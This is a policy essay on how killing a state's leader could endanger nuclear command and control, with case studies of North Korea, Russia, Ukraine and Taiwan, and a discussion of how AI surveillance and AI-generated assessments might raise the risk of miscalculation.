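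Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to hit back after being attacked. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to undermine it. An attacker could destroy the other side's weapons, build defences good enough to stop them, or disable the networks that carry the launch order. Killing the leader would be part of the third approach, and might look easiest because a country has hundreds of weapons but only one leader.

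Some governments have tried to remedy this problem by digging deep command bunkers or keeping the leader and his successors apart. From 1961 to 1990 the US Air Force always had a command plane in the air, with a general on board who could take over if the command posts on the ground were destroyed. Succession laws help too, but a successor has to know he is now in charge and be able to prove it to the people who launch the missiles.

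Another remedy is predelegation, or giving subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons if the leader is dead or out of reach. President Eisenhower gave some senior American commanders such authority in the 1950s. Each new British prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, who open it only if they conclude that the government no longer exists.

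The Soviet Union came closest to automating retaliation. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was built to send launch orders after an American strike had killed the leadership. The leadership would activate it in a crisis. If contact with Moscow then failed and sensors detected nuclear explosions, officers in a deep bunker could fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles. According to the best accounts, the last step in the system, which people outside Russia often call the Dead Hand, was left to those officers rather than being automated. Russian commanders have said that it still works.

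In theory, Perimeter also had a calming effect. A Soviet leader who trusted it did not have to fire at the first warning, because he knew his country would retaliate even if he waited and died.

Iran applied the same idea to its conventional forces. Mohan (2026), a retired Indian air vice-marshal, describes its "decentralised mosaic defence", which spread command across many units so that no single strike could paralyse them. The doctrine is now a common explanation for how Iran kept fighting after Khamenei's death. Delegating control of nuclear missiles would be more dangerous, because a local commander who misjudged the situation could destroy a city rather than bomb the wrong base.

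### Always and never

A nuclear command system must ensure that weapons always fire when the leader orders it and never fire otherwise. Most measures that help meet one of these requirements make the other harder to meet.

Suppose an officer may launch if he loses contact with the leader, and that he wrongly launches in 10 percent of ambiguous alarms and wrongly holds back in 10 percent of real attacks. These numbers are hypothetical. If a second officer with the same error rates must agree, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a wrongful launch falls to 1 percent per alarm. But the chance that they fail to retaliate against a real attack rises to 19 percent, because either officer can block the launch. If either can launch alone, the chance of a wrongful launch is 19 percent and the chance of failing to retaliate is 1 percent.

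Even a 1 percent risk of a wrongful launch per ambiguous alarm adds up during a long crisis. Over five alarms, the chance of at least one wrongful launch is about 4.9 percent (1 − 0.99^5). Over twenty, it is about 18 percent.

The second officer helps only if he can be right when the first is wrong. If both accept the same AI-generated assessment, they make the same mistakes. The risk per alarm then returns to 10 percent, and the risk over five alarms is about 41 percent. A government could keep its two-person rule and still lose most of the protection it provides.

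In practice, a false alarm also affects how officers interpret the next alarm. They may become more sceptical, or they may decide that the enemy is testing them before the real attack.

### How AI surveillance could worsen a crisis

Leaders feared decapitation long before AI, as Perimeter shows. AI could make the fear more constant by letting an enemy follow a leader's guards, cars and aides every day instead of occasionally. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an adversary's AI could threaten command and control in new ways. It adds that the superpowers took decades to develop procedures for managing nuclear danger, and that no equivalent exists for AI more advanced than people.

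Both sides could feel pressure to act first. An attacker who has found a leader has to strike before the leader moves, which is why Israel and the United States rescheduled the start of their war to coincide with one meeting. A leader who believes he could soon be killed has less reason to wait for diplomacy and more reason to delegate launch authority early.

Fast software could leave a leader even less time to decide. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that AI will shorten the time for human judgment and that commanders may receive algorithm-generated menus that omit more creative options. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, makes a related argument, using Russia as the main case. Traditional deterrence theory assumes that the threat of mutual destruction makes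 rational leaders cautious, but Zatsepina argues that AI adds speed, opacity and bias to decisions the theory assumes are rational.

Surveillance can also look like preparation for an attack. Intelligence services follow foreign leaders for many reasons, including to learn whether they want war. The same record of where a president's guards park can help an analyst judge his mood or a pilot choose a target. A leader who discovers that a foreign service has hacked his guards' phones cannot know why, and after Khamenei's death he would probably assume it was planning to kill him.

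A leader who fears being targeted would worry more if the same enemy also seemed able to find his nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that AI could make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines, and that every nuclear power would then have to assume a greater risk of losing its arsenal. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, likewise thinks that reliable tracking of submarines could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). A leader can tolerate being easy to find if his submarines are safe and their crews know what to do, but if he doubts both, he has a strong reason to use the weapons while he can.

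Leaders may isolate themselves to avoid being found, as Khamenei's successor has done, and this could cut them off from the people who could calm them down. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy spent days arguing with his advisers and exchanged letters with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. A president hiding in a bunker without a phone could do little of either. He would depend more on whatever summary reached him, and perhaps on the software that wrote it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Kenneth Payne, who thinks that an AI programmed to assume a rational opponent might have made mistakes in 1962 that the officials avoided.

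Finally, a government might mistake a conventional strike on its leader for the start of a nuclear war. Officers who lose contact with the leader may not know why. A conventional bomb can kill the person at the top of the nuclear chain of command as effectively as a nuclear one, so the officers might reasonably expect an attack on the arsenal to follow.

Shared communications make this more likely. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that the Pentagon plans to connect nuclear command and communications to a joint command network that uses AI to sort incoming information. An enemy that attacked the network to slow down American bombers might unintentionally interfere with nuclear orders too.

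India and Pakistan may already have had a near miss of this kind in their 2025 war. Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during the war, but he gives no details. India struck an air base near the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, but has denied hitting a nuclear site. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is reassuring, but this is only one case.

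Better surveillance could also calm a crisis. A government that can see that the enemy's missile launchers have not moved has less reason to believe a false alarm, and software may be good at spotting faulty sensors. But a government that thinks its leader is a target may trust reassuring evidence less than alarming evidence.

Leaders might also automate more of their nuclear retaliation. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises an experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggests that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. A leader who fears being killed therefore has a reason to tell his enemies that nobody will be able to stop the retaliation.

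### Korea

North Korea has made roughly that threat. South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, has helped to provoke it with a three-part strategy. Under Kill Chain, the South would strike the North's missiles when it detected signs of a launch. Missile defences would try to stop any that were still launched. Under Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, the South would strike the people who ordered the attack. The targets include underground hideouts that the North's leaders might use, according to Australian Defence Magazine (2025). The strategy assumes that Kim Jong Un, the North's leader, values his own life more than anything he could gain from a nuclear attack.

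The South has been buying the weapons for this. Its army began to deploy the Hyunmoo-5, a missile for destroying leadership bunkers, in late 2025, The Asia Business Daily reports. The South first tested a hypersonic glide vehicle, a very fast weapon that manoeuvres in flight, in October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea conducts 1st test launch of hypersonic glide vehicle* (2026).

These missiles might still fail to kill Kim. An expert quoted in VOI's *South Korea Deploys Hyunmoo-V Monster Missiles to Front Line Units* says the North's facilities are often 100 to 150 metres deep and no conventional weapon can completely destroy them.

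That limit could make a crisis more dangerous. If the South cannot reach Kim in his deepest bunker, its best chance is to strike before he gets there, as Israel did with Khamenei. That gives Kim a reason to go underground early. South Korean analysts who saw him disappear might take it as the last step before a nuclear attack, which is when Kill Chain is supposed to begin.

The South's own missiles add to the pressure. *KTSSMing Them Softly* (Eveleth, 2026) reports that South Korea deployed more than 300 short-range missiles during 2024 in fixed concrete blockhouses packed closely together at three sites. The North could try to destroy many of them at once, so a South Korean commander who expected an attack might want to fire them first.

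#### What North Korean law requires

North Korea adopted a new nuclear law in September 2022, and Kim cited Kill Chain as a sign that the situation was getting worse, according to *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*. The law gives Kim sole authority over nuclear weapons, but if an attack endangers the command system, it requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, interprets this requirement as a warning that killing the leadership would not disable the arsenal.

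The condition is broad because the command system can be in danger while Kim is still alive. Cyberattacks and phone disruption like those that accompanied the strike on Tehran might convince North Korean officers that the law already requires them to fire. APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* concludes that the clause greatly increases the risk of nuclear use by accident or miscalculation.

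In May 2026 many news outlets reported that North Korea had gone further and written automatic retaliation into its constitution (e.g. The News International's *North Korea ‘will fire nuclear weapon’ if Kim is killed*, 2026). Al Majalla repeated a claim that parliament had made the change in March, explicitly in response to Khamenei's death.

The constitution's text does not support the first claim. Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and says he "may also delegate authority" to the state's nuclear command organisation, according to the translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026). The article does not order anyone to fire. The reports seem to have confused the constitution with the 2022 law. Some cited Article 3, which in the constitution is about citizenship, according to the Pyongyang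 Examiner's translation (2026).

South Korea's government released the text of North Korea's revised constitution in May. North Korea published the text itself in November, and it confirmed the changes already reported, according to Reddy (2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*).

The link to Khamenei is also doubtful. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it highly probable that the article only made public, in broad terms, plans North Korea had held for years. The new constitution combines revisions from several parliamentary sessions since 2021. But parliament met only about three weeks after the strike on Tehran, so Khamenei's death could have influenced the decision to publicize the plans. An analyst at a Seoul institute, quoted in EurAsian Times' *Maduro Gone, Khamenei Killed* (2026), thought the threat now felt "much more real in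 Pyongyang".

#### Would Kim really delegate?

Kim has good military reasons to delegate. The Institute for the Study of War points out that North Korea is spreading its weapons across more types of launcher, and that mobile units hiding in remote areas could lose contact with him. In *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine*, Han (2026) estimates that the country has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and describes realistic exercises in which its forces simulate nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts. Han takes these exercises as a sign that the forces have become good at authenticating orders.

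But a dictator who lets his generals launch nuclear weapons without him also makes it easier for them to remove him. An earlier study, 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), describes Kim as having to balance the arsenal's deterrent value against his highly personal style of rule. He may well announce that he can delegate launch authority and then avoid doing so until the last moment. The Soviet Union did the reverse. It built Perimeter but kept it secret, which gave up much of the system's value as a deterrent.

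The threat can work even if Kim has not delegated launch authority, because an attacker has to plan for the possibility that he has. But delegating it hastily during a crisis could be the worst arrangement, since officers with little practice in using that authority would receive it just as alarms were becoming more frequent.

The 2026 US threat assessment, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Seeks Nuclear Recognition for U.S. Talks*, found that North Korea "is likely to remain deterred". This is more reassuring about a deliberate attack than about a launch by officers who think the other side has already started the war.

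### Russia and Ukraine

Only one side in this war has nuclear weapons. If Russia killed President Zelensky, it would violate the norm, but Ukraine has no nuclear command for the killing to disrupt. Kyiv has reported repeated attempts on his life. In May 2024 its security service said it had arrested two colonels from the state guard for helping a Russian plot to kill him. Naftali Bennett, who was Israel's prime minister when Russia invaded, later said that Putin had promised him in March 2022 not to kill Zelensky, a promise that did not last if both accounts are true.

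An attempt to kill Putin would risk nuclear escalation. In December 2025 Russia claimed that Ukraine had sent 91 drones towards his residence at Valdai, in north-west Russia. Hahn repeats the figure in *Leadership Decapitations* and speculates, without offering evidence, that American officials had tricked President Trump into keeping Putin there. Ukraine denied the attack, and American intelligence officials reportedly concluded that Ukraine had not targeted Putin or his residence.

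The episode is therefore poor evidence that Ukraine tried to kill Putin, but it does illustrate how hard such claims are to settle. A nuclear power can accuse its enemy of trying to kill its leaders, sincerely or not, and other governments may need days to check. Russia used its claim to threaten retaliation and a tougher position in peace talks.

Under its written nuclear doctrine, Russia could have used the claim to justify much more. The doctrine allows nuclear use after an attack on important government or military sites if the attack would disrupt nuclear retaliation. Since November 2024 it has also listed reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the border as grounds for nuclear use. But Russia's threshold seems to be much higher than this wording suggests. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged or destroyed strategic bombers at several Russian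 bases, and Russia responded with conventional weapons.

Putin may have become more cautious about his own safety after Khamenei's death. An opinion piece in Geopolitical Monitor reports that he mostly appeared by video for about two weeks in March 2026, that the authorities periodically shut down mobile internet in central Moscow, and that his bodyguards proposed a three-square-kilometre security zone around his residence in Sochi. The article treats all this as proof of fear, but the internet shutdowns have another plausible explanation, since Russia had used them for months against Ukrainian drones that navigate over mobile networks.

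Russian law makes the prime minister acting president, although the article also claims that Russia has no mechanism for succession. Generals might not obey him at once, and those first hours would be the most dangerous. Because of Perimeter, an attacker could not assume that the confusion would prevent retaliation.

### A Taiwan crisis

Taiwan's president would be the most exposed leader in a war over the island. In 2015 Chinese state television showed soldiers at a training ground attacking a building that closely resembled Taiwan's presidential office. China might hope that killing or capturing the president would lead Taiwan to surrender before American forces arrived. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so such a strike would not endanger a nuclear command system.

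Killing Taiwan's president could still make a nuclear crisis harder to end. The vice president would take over with little room to compromise with the government responsible for the killing. Robert Pape, an air power scholar, argues in *What Vox Couldn't Publish* that a strike on a leader turns a conflict into a test of whether the government can survive, so restraint looks like weakness and retaliation becomes "proof of life". If the United States had joined the war, it and China would be fighting over a question that Taiwan's leaders could not easily settle.

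In a war with China, the United States would have little to gain from killing Xi Jinping, because it would need him to end the war and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. But American commanders would have strong reasons to attack the radars, communications and missile units that China was using against their ships. Some Chinese missiles, such as the DF-26, can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Attacks on the conventional force could therefore cut Beijing off from some of its nuclear units, and Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States was preparing to destroy their arsenal or kill them.

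AI could make this worse by making American surveillance look more complete than it is. If Xi saw drones and satellites following his mobile launchers while hackers worked through Beijing's cameras, he could not be sure that Washington meant to keep the war conventional. The United States would face a similar problem if China attacked satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear American forces. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* finds that the United States, Russia and China are all quickly adding AI to their nuclear infrastructure but have not agreed on what human control would mean in practice.

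### Why nuclear powers may still hold back

The main reason for optimism is that killing a leader does not remove his country's weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed alongside Lalwani by 80,000 Hours, says nuclear submarines are hard to find because the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines make less noise than the ocean around them. Machine learning could combine faint signals from many sensors, but the other side could jam those sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers.

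An attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same time, along with the mobile launchers hidden in tunnels and under bridges. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, but the United States still did not attempt a disarming strike.

Even if a country's weapons survive an attack, someone still has to give the order to use them. But predelegation and systems like Perimeter mean that an attacker would have to stop several people. Suppose the attacker has a 90 percent chance of success at each of four tasks: killing the leader, cutting off the successors, stopping any delegated commanders and destroying the submarines. If the tasks are independent, the chance of succeeding at all four is about 66 percent. In the decision model, no plausible benefit would outweigh the remaining one-in-three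 chance of nuclear retaliation.

Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president probably would not, and that doubt would help keep the peace. Lalwani and Winter-Levy allow for one exception: if AI progressed too fast for the other side to develop countermeasures, an attack could temporarily seem feasible.

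Hotlines help leaders clear up misunderstandings. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A president could use one to tell a rival that he had nothing to do with an explosion near the rival's residence. But a hotline works only if someone with authority is alive, reachable and willing to reveal that he is near a phone. A government can also refuse to answer, as North Korea did when it stopped taking the South's routine calls in April 2023.

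### Leaders with nuclear weapons and leaders without

None of this protects leaders who lack nuclear weapons. Qaddafi, Hussein, Maduro and Khamenei had none when American or Israeli forces attacked or seized them. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) reports that in August 2026 Trump noted that Kim had 57 nuclear warheads and predicted that he "will be fine as long as we have a smart president". On the same occasion, Trump said Iran could not be allowed a nuclear weapon. He was also trying to arrange a meeting with Kim.

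Kim's nuclear weapons are only one difference between him and Khamenei. He also has artillery within range of Seoul and a defence treaty with Russia, and China would not welcome a war on its border. But other governments will notice that Kim is negotiating and Khamenei is dead. If they conclude that only a nuclear arsenal keeps a leader safe, killing Khamenei may encourage the spread of nuclear weapons, which would create more crises in which a strike on a leader could lead to disaster.

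Great powers' restraint toward one another's leaders is also weak evidence for the norm, since fear of retaliation alone could explain why the United States does not try to kill Xi or Putin.

### Measures to reduce the risk

Governments have made the most progress on promises to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists such statements by the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Trump administration reaffirmed the American policy in May 2026. The list does not include North Korea or Israel.

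These promises are worth having, but the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions and are not discussing how to enforce them. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with former American officials, calls the US-China agreement only a starting point. A general who launched under delegated authority because of a false warning from an AI system would still satisfy most versions of the pledge, because he is human. The American version is broader because it also covers actions critical to informing the president's decision.

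Kimball also proposes that the nuclear powers build "firebreaks" into their command systems to block any AI action that might lead to nuclear escalation. Under his proposals, they would also abandon plans for prompt retaliation, report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and allow independent audits. Giving up prompt retaliation would probably help most, because officers would have hours instead of minutes to find out whether their leader is really dead. But Kimball notes that the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

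A pledge not to attack nuclear command would address decapitation more directly. It could cover leaders with launch authority, their bunkers, early-warning satellites and the networks that carry nuclear orders, and it could rule out cyberattacks as well as missile strikes. A 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan is a partial precedent. It bars each country from attacking the other's nuclear facilities, and the two have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. It covers sites such as reactors and enrichment plants, but not leaders or command posts.

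Such a pledge would be hard to verify, because a military can change a missile's target in minutes and secretly keep a file on a leader. But it would give governments a reason to stop rehearsing the killing of enemy leaders in military exercises, which other countries can see. Each country could also separate its nuclear communications from its conventional ones, so that an enemy could attack the conventional systems without cutting the nuclear ones, but the Pentagon plans to integrate the two more closely.

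South Korea would find the pledge hardest to accept. Its threat to kill Kim is one of the few it can make without American nuclear weapons, and the threat can deter him only if he hears it. South Korea might reasonably want something in return for the pledge.

The most useful concession from North Korea would be to let officers with delegated launch authority fire only after detecting a nuclear explosion, a condition Perimeter's operators reportedly had to meet. A jammed phone network or a conventional missile could not then set off a nuclear war by itself. Kim is unlikely to agree, because he fears a conventional missile attack most.
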